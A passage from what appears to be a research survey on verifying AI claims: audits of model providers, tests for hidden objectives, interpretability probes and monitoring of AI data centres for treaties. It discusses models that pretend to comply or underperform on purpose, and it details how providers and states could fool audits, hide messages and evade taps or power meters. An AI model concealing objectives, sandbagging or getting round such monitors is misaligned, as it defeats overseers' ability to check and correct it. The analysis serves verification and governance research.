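Forging a log is harder in practice. Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with errors of around 0.000001. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ from one another and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of the honest differences would therefore catch them. A verifier with the original hardware and software might require an exact match, and Suliman and colleagues report a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods cannot produce one.

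*The Measure of Deception* (2025) also proves that, under certain conditions, only a tiny fraction of possible data would work as a forgery. A forger is therefore unlikely to succeed by luck, but could search for such data deliberately. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact forgery may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. Nobody has proved this, so the verifier's protection currently depends on the failure of known attacks.

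Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make checkable claims only about its procedure, such as that it ran a particular deletion algorithm. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could give an auditor evidence of the run without exposing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes such a system, with defences against two published forging methods.

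*ZK-APEX* (2025) objects that proofs of full retraining take too much computation to be practical, and that even with such a proof, a company could choose batches of permitted examples that imitate the deleted ones. To prevent this, the auditor needs some control over the trainer's random choices, as with backdoors. The same problem would arise if a developer claimed to have kept copyrighted text out of its training data.

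### Providers that recognise the auditor

A company that recognises an auditor's questions can cheat without any cryptography, by answering them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators were using in its public advertising library. Meta reportedly then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the platform look cleaner than it was.

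A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's model 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and checks whether the approval rates differ by no more than a permitted amount. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so a lender whose gap is one point too wide can pass by changing two answers.

An auditor with black-box access through a single official channel cannot detect fairwashing, in which a platform gives the auditor fair answers while treating its users unfairly, because a fair model might have given the same answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) concludes that such an audit can establish that the interface complies, but not whether the platform does.

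A company can also answer honestly during an audit and then change its model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the company must keep its answers to the audited questions, in case the auditor repeats them. If its models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, those answers don't limit how it can answer other questions. After an audit of 10,000 out of a million possible applications, the company could change its answers to the other 990,000. No strategy for choosing questions then does better than picking them at random. In the paper's experiments, more flexible models were harder to audit robustly, and the paper argues that regulators need more than black-box access.

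An auditor can catch altered answers by comparing them with answers obtained independently, for example by posing as an ordinary user. This alone may not be enough. If the auditor has independent answers to 20 of the 400 questions, and the lender cannot tell which 20 but alters only two answers, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of them.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues would therefore make the company answer a much larger set of questions. A cryptographic protocol lets the auditor retrieve the answers that count without showing the company which ones they are. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the cheating easier to catch. The auditor still needs some independent answers, because otherwise the company could answer the whole set with a cleaned-up model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025)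 proposes using the auditor's knowledge of which answers are plausible, but this works less well if the company knows what the auditor expects.

To rule out a later swap, the auditor needs evidence that the audited model is the one in service. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide it, though they require heavy computation. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can certify what code it runs, could also provide it, but the auditor would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

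### The audit gap

A model with a hidden objective may itself adapt its answers. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes testing as a game in which a model can comply, defect or pretend to comply. If the evaluator cannot tell pretending from complying, a misaligned model never has a reason to comply sincerely. Seth and Sankarapu argue on this basis that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

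The argument assumes a model that never reveals its hidden objective. If a model revealed it in one of every 1,000 tests on average, 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose it, provided the evaluator recognised the slip. But nobody knows how close to perfect a future model's concealment might be. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that tests remain informative about behaviour under the conditions tested.

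Seth and Sankarapu also asked how far existing rules depend on claims that nobody can check. They examined 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and several voluntary codes. For each, they judged what level of access its accepted evidence assumes and what level independent evaluators routinely get, and called the difference the "audit gap". They rated an instrument green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if supervised access could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators do not currently have at scale. They rated three instruments red, 16 amber, and Singapore's part green and part amber. They gave no colour to a UN resolution.

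Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, did best because most of its claims can be settled by tests, such as the claim that a system meets a fixed standard for bias or robustness. Tests can settle a claim about bias only if the provider cannot tailor its answers. The lender above could fake its result by changing two of its 400 answers. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, because a model may underperform on purpose.

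The colours themselves are less reliable than the argument. Sorting the 21 instruments by the evidence they accept gives this tally:

| Evidence accepted, as coded | Green/amber | Amber | Red | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests only | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural tests and documents | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Some internal or state access | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| None recorded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

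Independent evaluators routinely run behavioural tests, so under the stated rule the eight amber instruments in the top row should be green. The five instruments in the next row have the same access code, but SB 53 is red and the other four, including the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, are amber.

Seth and Sankarapu's explanation of their SB 53 rating suggests where the inconsistency comes from. They rated the law red because tests and documents cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives. Here they compare the evidence with a claim, whereas their rule compares two levels of access. The claim is also partly their own inference. By their account, the law requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu take those reports to assume the absence of hidden objectives.

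They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. An appendix counts four red instruments where the main table has three, apparently because it counts SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, twice.

To test their coding, they recoloured five disputed amber instruments and still found that no instrument is verifiable in every part. Recolouring could hardly have overturned this main conclusion. If nobody can verify the absence of hidden objectives, every instrument that they read as requiring it has a gap, whatever its colour. The inventory therefore adds little independent support to the argument. They also acknowledge that many regulators deliberately ask for accountable procedures, because proof of outcomes is unattainable.

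### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already let outsiders test their models should also provide evidence from the models' internals. In their pilot scheme, a company might claim that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a linear probe, a simple classifier that should recognise such requests from the model's internal activity. The company would also identify components whose removal makes refusals drop sharply, and show that the mechanism first appeared during safety training. An independent evaluator would try to reproduce these results in a trusted execution environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

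This scheme does not address the claim that prompted it. It covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of unseen questions, such as whether a model refuses to help with weapons. That excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, since its refusals reveal little about what else it may be pursuing.

Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes trained to recognise deception caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. A probe this accurate would catch nearly all of these but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so about 99% of the responses it flagged would be honest.

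False alarms matter less if the evaluator only wants to know how often a model fails, because the evaluator can correct for the probe's errors. Srivastava calculates that with a probe that is right 95% of the time on both triggering and ordinary inputs, 1.2 million samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With a probe that is right 55% of the time, that number rises to 99 million. The samples must also come from real use, which an evaluator may not have seen before the model's release.

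*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises a problem that more samples would not solve. When a model pursues one objective but claims to pursue another, a probe may detect the conflict in its internal activity. A model that sincerely holds a harmful objective has no such conflict to detect. Its behaviour might still reveal the objective, but only if the tests included a situation in which the objective led to visible harm.

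A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring probe readings. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and require several kinds of evidence, partly because that makes the evidence harder to game. Auditors have had some success using internal evidence in auditing games, experiments in which one team hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it.

Scale is also an obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small component-removal experiments feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full experiments on models above 405 billion parameters are not yet practical there, and companies may be reluctant to share the weights from before safety training. If the pilot fails to produce reproducible evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose that governments ask developers to support narrower claims.

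## Design analysis: what monitoring of AI data centres can establish

An auditor who examines only a finished model has to trust the developer's account of its history. Monitoring the data centre adds evidence that the developer does not fully control, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that draw power and exchange data. Several groups have designed monitoring systems for AI treaties, but nobody has built a complete one. Analysing the designs can still show what they would establish if every part worked, and which parts those findings depend on.

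### Six layers of verification

States could build up to six largely independent layers of verification to make the four checks that Baker and colleagues set out for declared and undeclared compute. The first uses security features inside the AI chips, which could log what the chips do. Two more use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy the data passing along cables, and sensors measure quantities such as power use. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

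Only the layers that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of open problems. For example, nobody has a proven way to confirm from a cluster's tapped data that the cluster ran only the claimed work.

The chance that an insider would report a violation is hard to estimate. If 100 people know about the violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If only ten people know, it is about 10%. A government can keep the group small, choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talks, so the true chance could be much lower.

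Several weak layers of monitoring can make a strong system. Three layers that each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5% of the time. However, taps and sensors are not fully independent, because both need physical security and a trusted cluster of computers to analyse their data. A single failure could therefore disable both.

Security features inside the chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace insecure chips to get them. Inspectors could attach some taps and sensors to chips already in use, which matters if a treaty has to start soon.

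### Following one request

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) describes a system of this kind for existing data centres. The working paper, published by the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a severe threat model in which the prover is a government working with all its companies and the verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the prover's secrets. Both have the best hackers in the world. The design also assumes that neither government wants to be caught cheating, since one that no longer cared could cut the cables.

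Suppose a user asks a chatbot in a monitored data centre to summarise a report. The request travels along a cable into a group of servers containing perhaps a few hundred chips, and the summary returns along the same cable. A network tap copies the traffic in both directions. The tap is deliberately too simple to separate one request from the next. It calculates a hash of each group of packets, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.

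The hash is a cryptographic commitment. The verifier receives the hash, while the prover keeps the data in case the verifier later asks to check it. Like the seals on the warehouse crates, the hash stops the prover from swapping an incriminating record for an innocent one before the draw. The prover also writes a manifest to declare what each stretch of traffic was for. In this case, the prover would declare that certain hashes cover a question to a particular model and the model's answer.

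The two sides have to agree on how much traffic each hash should cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that a single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean recomputing a month of work. Shorter periods are quicker to check but produce more hashes to store.

Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, so that the prover, the verifier and a third party each have one they trust. Each cluster checks that the data match the hash, reassembles the request, runs the declared model on it again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. Each cluster can also check whether the model is on an approved list and whether the user asked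 for something prohibited.

The clusters then compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. If the chosen hashes pass, the verifier learns only that they passed. Because the prover keeps the original data, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so a prover who cheats would have to evade future methods as well as current ones.

### When the answers do not match

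If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. A mismatch is harder to interpret when the verifier reruns the model and gets a different output. The prover may have lied about which model it ran, or a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip. If honest recomputation went wrong once in 10,000 times, a verifier making 11,000 checks a day would face about one false alarm daily. Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing to identify the common causes of error, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

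AI chips can give different answers to the same input even when they are working properly. They round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which can be enough to make the model output a different word. The verifier cannot simply accept approximate matches, because the prover could hide messages in the permitted differences.

Cankaya would have the prover record everything that affects the order of the additions, including the type of chip, the software versions, the way the model is spread across chips and the number of requests processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single integer. With this information, even a different type of chip could reproduce the calculation by imitating the original chip, though more slowly.

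Recomputing a large model also takes powerful chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya would pair each powerful machine with a much simpler computer that one side trusts. The simple computer passes on the request but withholds the recorded answer, so that a compromised machine has to run the model instead of copying the answer.

As a result, the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Both must trust only simple optical components, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, describes a more demanding scheme in which the two sides build a data centre that both have verified. The report still considers verification of data-centre AI possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

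### How many records to check

The verifier cannot recompute everything, because that would take about as much computing as the original work. Suppose it checks each record with probability q, independently of the others, and m records are false. Each false record goes unchecked with probability 1 − q, so all of them go unchecked with probability (1 − q)^m. The verifier catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m.

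If the verifier checks one record in a thousand (q = 0.001), it has a 63% chance of catching a prover with 1,000 false records, a 95% chance with 3,000, and a 0.1% chance with one. At a given q, these chances do not depend on the total number of records.

Cankaya instead uses the formula for clean test records, where n is the number of checks and p is the share of false records. The two versions give almost the same result because both depend mainly on the average number of false records in the sample, which is qm in one and np in the other.

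Cankaya applies the rule to 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Checking about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million, would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.028% of all requests were false. That still allows almost five million false requests a day. If all requests take similar amounts of computing, however, the false ones would occupy only about 56 chips, far fewer than the thousands that concern Baker and colleagues.

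A prover that keeps cheating also faces a new random sample of checks every day. If 0.01% of its requests are false, 11,000 daily checks have roughly a two-thirds chance of exposing it on the first day and a 96% chance within three days.

The rule works best against violations that need a lot of traffic. A prover who secretly trained a one-terabyte model and sent it out disguised as 10-kilobyte chatbot answers would need 100 million false records, and a verifier who checked only one record in ten million would almost certainly find at least one. But if a user gets forbidden help with a weapon, the evidence may be in a single record. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose the hardest violation to detect.

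These figures also assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If half of the false records passed the check, the chance of catching a prover with 3,000 false records would fall from 95% to 78%. The prover must also be unable to predict which records will be drawn, as in the warehouse example.

### What else were the chips doing?

Recomputation can confirm that the recorded traffic came from declared work, but the chips may have done other work that produced no traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* relies on the idea that if enough declared work is confirmed, the chips had no time left for anything else, so the verifier has to know how much work the chips could have done.

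Suppose the 200,000 chips could have answered 20 billion requests a day instead of the declared 17 billion. The unused 15% equals 30,000 chips working full time, more than 500 times the 56 chips that could escape the sampling. Chips can be idle for innocent reasons, such as low demand at night. More sampling would not show whether these chips were idle, because the work in question would have left no records.

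Electricity meters could narrow the gap, since hidden work uses power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a perfectly accurate meter that the prover cannot tamper with. Even then, the verifier does not know how much energy each operation takes, because that depends on the chips' speed, the number formats and the data, all of which the prover controls. Suppose the verifier expects one unit of energy per operation, but the chips need only 0.7. The chips could then do 43% more operations than the prover declared without exceeding the expected meter reading.

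A meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran, since other work could have used the same power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* assumes that the declared work ran and leaves confirming it to other methods, such as recomputation. If recomputation verifies the declared work, meter readings can put an upper limit on how much other work could have run alongside it.

The verifier could also try to leave no memory free for hidden work by filling a server's memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server can read its own memory in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, but fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A slow reply would suggest that the server had moved the random data elsewhere to make room for something else. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a device on a data centre's network could measure this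 difference reliably.

### Outside the taps

A tap in a known data centre provides no evidence about a hidden one. If a state might have 5,000 chips at a secret site, reducing the number it could cheat with at its declared sites from 56 to six would make little difference.

Data can also leave a known site without passing a tap. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and power lines can carry signals out of a building. Cankaya aims to limit these leaks rather than block them completely, and thinks shielding, filters and deliberate noise could keep them below a few thousand bits per second. At that speed, smuggling out a large model would take decades or centuries. But a technician with a memory card could do it in an afternoon, so the design also depends on guards to control who enters the building and which devices they touch.

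Traffic that does pass the taps may contain hidden messages. Network packets have fields that computers can fill with nearly arbitrary values, which a prover could use as a code. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Either side could abuse sole control of the numbers, so each commits to a number before it learns the other's, and the device combines the two. The device does not alter the users' own words, so a prompt could still carry hidden data into the data centre.

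Even a perfect match shows only that the declared program turns a particular input into a particular output. A training step also turns an input into an output, so it could pass the same check. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for recognising training from a program's code.

A treaty could avoid this problem by allowing only programs and models on an approved list. Inspectors would then compare each program with the list instead of working out what unfamiliar code does. But they would have to examine every new model and software update before its first use, and a state might not want to show a rival its latest code.

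Monitors could also identify training from its physical effects. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers have trained classifiers that use power, network and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They obtained that figure in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

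The taps are also better suited to monitoring chatbots than training. A chatbot's questions and answers are small, and a few hundred chips can handle them without help from other chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The verifier would have to place the whole cluster inside one monitored perimeter or find a way to tap the much faster connections between chips. For most of the chips, verifying the promise of "no undeclared training run" may therefore depend on showing that they were busy answering requests.

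### Whose machine recomputes the work?

In Cankaya's design, the verifier has its own cluster in the sealed facility, so it knows exactly which program ran and can check whether the program is on the approved list. But this also means a rival government's computer handles the model's weights and users' private messages.

If the prover's machine alone recomputes the work, these secrets stay on hardware that the prover trusts. The verifier sees commitments to the machine's inputs and outputs and can compare them with the commitments from the taps. The verifier cannot trust the machine's report of what code ran, so the check has to rely on what it can measure from outside.

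Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed such a check in 2026. They call a workload "compartmentalized" if it divides into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. The prover commits to a model and its software in advance. It must then be able to reproduce any sampled answer using only that model, that software and a small amount of new data, such as the user's request.

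Suppose the limit for new data is 2 megabytes, enough for a request of about a million tokens. Training on a trillion tokens would require a million times as much. The prover could split the training into many small steps, but each step has to start from the latest weights and other training data, which for a very large model can fill 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the limit. The verifier can therefore rule out ordinary large-scale training from the amounts of data and computing, without interpreting the code.

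The limits might not prevent a developer from training a small addition to a fixed model, because this requires carrying far less data from one step to the next. The method also provides no information about users' requests, so it cannot show whether they are using the model for a prohibited purpose.

A zero-knowledge proof could combine some advantages of both approaches. The prover would show that a model it had committed to produced a given answer, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the prover's machine. Trusted execution environments are faster, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours zero-knowledge proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip manufacturer.

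The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a chip produces about 108 proofs a day. The verifier needs only a sample, so 100 of the 200,000 chips could supply the 11,000 daily checks for a model of this size. Researchers disagree about how much computation proofs would require for frontier models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that proofs could even cover the training of such models.

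Existing proof systems also work with integers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. To confirm an exact match with the recorded traffic, a proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding, which Cankaya describes as an open problem. Most of these systems require the prover to reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a company may regard as a trade secret.

Proofs that require less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of the model's internal calculations and reveals only a few entries that the verifier chooses. This takes milliseconds, where earlier methods took minutes. The method relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal activity, so a substitute that behaves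 almost like the declared model would be harder to catch. It also assumes that the developer trained the model correctly.

### Keeping the prover's secrets

The prover also needs a guarantee that the verifier will learn only what the two sides have agreed. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The verifier's taps are an obvious risk to confidentiality because they handle all the traffic and send signals outside the data centre.

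An optical splitter guards against a dishonest tap by giving the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own records and checks that they match. A tap could still hide information in the timing or exact shape of its light pulses, so the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and sends it on at different times. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover has not changed the hashes.

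Some leakage may remain, and how much it matters depends on the size of the secret. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds, and a user's 1,000-word message less than a minute. A limit on the leakage rate that protects the model's weights may do almost nothing to protect the ideas behind the model or the privacy of its users.

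Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in the sealed facility, where the verifier's programmable computers work directly with secret data. The facility needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, but it may occupy only three server racks, which would make that protection more practical.

The facility's verdicts can also leak information. If the verifier's cluster deliberately disagrees with the others, the missing result is a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and suggests limiting the number of faults. The leak could be larger if the cluster can choose which check to disrupt, since the position of one fault among a million checks can convey about 20 bits. The prover would therefore want a very low limit, but that leaves little room for the accidental malfunctions that any large system will have.

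### Which parts are ready

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has rated the feasibility of two sets of mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates each of 20 mechanisms that involve chips and data centres as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature. Counters inside chips, for example, could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the counters everywhere.

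Ansari argues that, against a state, the hardware should leave evidence of any tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections. It does not have to be impossible to break. A state could take apart a few chips in a laboratory, but it could hardly do this secretly to thousands. A more serious danger is that a state might compromise the design or the factory and put the same weakness into every chip.

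*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 further mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use and rates 15 as deployable, which means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Many of the mechanisms, such as usage records and access controls, depend on the company that runs the model to operate them honestly. None is adequate against the adversary in Cankaya's design, a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

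The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

Neither set has a separate entry for network taps or for recomputation on the prover's machine alone. In the table below, recomputation on the verifier's machine is given Ansari's rating for proofs of training, which also involve repeating a sample of the work. "Needs research" stands for Ansari's category of research and development.

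| Method | What it could establish | Main assumptions | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The chips and cables at a known site match the declaration on the day of the visit | Inspectors can go everywhere on the site | Deployable |
| Power metering | A rough limit on how much work a site did | The meter is accurate, and the verifier knows how little energy an operation can take | Deployable for rough estimates |
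| Network taps with hashes | The prover has not rewritten its traffic records | All traffic passes the taps, and guards prevent tampering | Design stage; no rating |
| Recomputation on the verifier's machine | Declared programs produced all but a small share of the recorded traffic | The draw is random, replay is exact and the facility does not leak | Needs research |
| Recomputation on the prover's machine alone | The sampled outputs needed little new data or computing | The prover fixed the model and software in advance, and the limits exclude training | Proposed in 2026; no rating |
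| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer | The model that the prover committed to produced the answer | The proof system is sound and affordable | Needs research |
| Trusted execution environment | A particular program ran on the chip | The manufacturer is honest and the chip resists attack | Near-term for models in use; needs research for treaties |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | The owner cannot alter the counter without leaving evidence | Needs research |

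## Adversarial review of written proposals

The review starts by listing everything that must be true for the promise to hold. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) describes such a list for company boards that have to approve an AI strategy. Each entry records an assumption, the evidence for it and an observation that would disprove it. Janssen grades the evidence as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or, if it is missing or withheld, unknown. The grades are not probabilities, and Janssen has not yet tried the method on real decisions.

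For each assumption, the reviewer then imagines an adversary with the motive and means to break it, and looks for a case where every check passes and the promise still fails. In the warehouse example, that case is the company with a second warehouse. The reviewer estimates how much harm this could do, and the designers repair the plan, perhaps by adding a search for other sites. The repair adds new assumptions, so the reviewer goes through the list again.

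### Plan A and its data links

Plan A is the main proposal in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and each country can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapses.

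The authors had already tested the plan with "scenario scrutiny", their term for writing a detailed, plausible story in which a policy succeeds. Such a story can expose missing steps, but its writers also decide what the cheats in it will try. Outsiders are therefore still needed to attack the plan, and the authors invited criticism.

Under the plan, monitored data centres would at first run only existing models, and checks on permitted training would come later. The authors estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. An outside reviewer, a self-described non-expert, used the low end of that range to set a target for slowing training on the monitored chips. If 0.1% of compute is hidden, a thousandfold slowdown makes the monitored chips about as useful to a cheat as the hidden ones, and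 slowing training further achieves little. If 1.4% is hidden, a slowdown of about seventyfold would make them equally useful.

The reviewer first examined Plan A's proposal to remove the fast internal network that connects racks of AI chips. Training relies on this network, while a separate outer network mostly carries prompts and answers. The proposal assumes that the outer network is too slow for training. The reviewer used rough figures from ChatGPT to estimate that the outer network carries about one terabyte per second per rack and the internal one about four, so removing the internal network might slow training very little.

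The fix is to limit the outer network as well. At 10 megabytes per second, which may be enough for text, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights. In ordinary training, racks exchange these corrections every few seconds.

The repaired plan assumes that training needs frequent, complete exchanges, but developers have already trained a model with 72 billion parameters using infrequent, compressed ones. The reviewer scaled up that run's figures and got a slowdown of only about tenfold, a hundredth of the target. The extrapolation is shaky, because the run linked 20 groups of chips and a frontier run might need to link thousands. The limit may also be impractical for models that generate video, which have to send out far more data than models that write text.

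One of Plan A's authors replied by pointing out another weakness. The reviewer had focused on outgoing data, but incoming data matter too, because a hidden site and a monitored one could split the work. A limit strict enough for either site alone may be too loose for both together.

The reviewer also asked how recomputation would distinguish training from ordinary use, since a training step can pass the same check. The author answered that the verifier's machine would accept only approved programs and models, and admitted that the plan had not made this clear. The author also accepted that such a machine might leak research secrets and users' messages, and listed the size of that leak as an open question. The plan also calls for periodic memory wipes, which took about a day per rack in a first test. The reviewer asked why a chip's memory matters if the verifier checks everything that leaves,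 and the author described the wipes as a backup in case data escapes by a route the taps miss.

Exact recomputation may also require more work than its speed suggests. One commenter pointed out that the AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of only 5% from making its computations reproducible. A critic of a similar design objected that a single unpredictable component in the software prevents an exact match, and that any update can introduce one. Both can be right, because reproducible software could run almost at full speed and still need constant work to keep it reproducible.

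The reviewer also attacked a method that Plan A leaves out, recognising training from power readings. The method assumes that a trainer cannot shape the readings. Using one graphics chip and the AI model Fable, the reviewer produced a genuine training run whose power draw roughly traced the outline of a reclining man. Classifiers reached 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but they may be less accurate when a trainer deliberately disguises the run.

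Even effective limits might work only for a while. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers several measures, including memory wipes every few minutes and recomputation that cuts hidden traffic below 0.01% of capacity. It estimates that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. That estimate excludes rapid research by AI systems, so it may not hold in the situation a slowdown is meant to prevent.

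### The cost of a proof

Researchers usually dismiss zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as requiring too much computation. Pal, Zahran and colleagues called them infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), and Plan A included a similar warning. The reviewer's own trials on tiny models seemed to confirm this, since proving that a particular model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing the token.

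The reviewer argued that this might still be feasible, because the verifier needs proofs only for a random sample. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, and proving a token takes a million times as much compute as generating it, the data centre can prove 0.001/1,000,000 of its tokens, or one in a billion. On average, a prover could then produce about a billion false tokens before one was sampled. At a few bytes each, those tokens could carry a few gigabytes of hidden data, which the reviewer considered tolerable.

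The Plan A author, who had pictured a proof for every token rather than for a sample chosen afterwards, agreed. But after talking to specialists, the author reported another source of overhead. A model produces each token from all the text before it, and the specialists said the proof would have to cover every token of that context. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, the overhead would rise from a million to ten billion.

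The reviewer saw a way to avoid this. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it does not have to recalculate them. If the prover committed to these stored results, it could prove the latest step alone. However, each step would then output new intermediate results as well as a token. For one large model, this output would be about 30 kilobytes per step, according to another ChatGPT estimate. A billion false steps could carry tens of terabytes, so the reviewer raised the estimate of possible hidden traffic from gigabytes to that amount.

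The context adds a factor of about 10,000 either way. If the prover instead proved the whole context each time, the same budget would cover one token in ten trillion. Ten trillion false tokens, at a few bytes each, also come to tens of terabytes.

The reviewer still thought this "doesn't seem too bad", but that depends on the promise. Suppose a prover wants to send a secretly trained one-terabyte model to a hidden site. At 30 kilobytes per false step, the transfer takes about 33 million false steps, and a verifier who samples one step in a billion has only a 3% chance of catching it. Under the original estimate of three bytes per token, it would have taken more than 300 billion false tokens, and the verifier would almost certainly have caught it.

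In November 2026, FlashProve made the million-fold figure obsolete. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the system, which produces proofs that a specific model generated a specific reply, and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested it on a 400-billion-parameter model. The overhead was about 72-fold per chip, or 94-fold under the heaviest load.

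If proving a request takes 100 times as much compute as running it, 0.1% of a data centre's compute could prove one request in 100,000. If each request has about 1,000 tokens and only the tokens can carry hidden data, a prover should expect to be caught after sending a few hundred megabytes of it. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one chip, so two chips could handle the 11,000 daily checks in Cankaya's example. The older system zkLLM would have needed about 100 chips for a much smaller model. Cankaya ranked zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for "if and when they mature", and they now look much closer to mature in terms of the compute they need.

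The soundness of these proof systems still needs work. Plan A had pointed to earlier systems whose flaws let provers prove false statements undetected. More sampling does not help against such a flaw, because a prover who can forge one proof can forge them all. Anthropic's team addressed this by writing computer-checked proofs of the protocol and a slow reference verifier that accepts only what those proofs cover. According to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code all match, and somebody still has to compare them by hand.

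### Deciding what the evidence means

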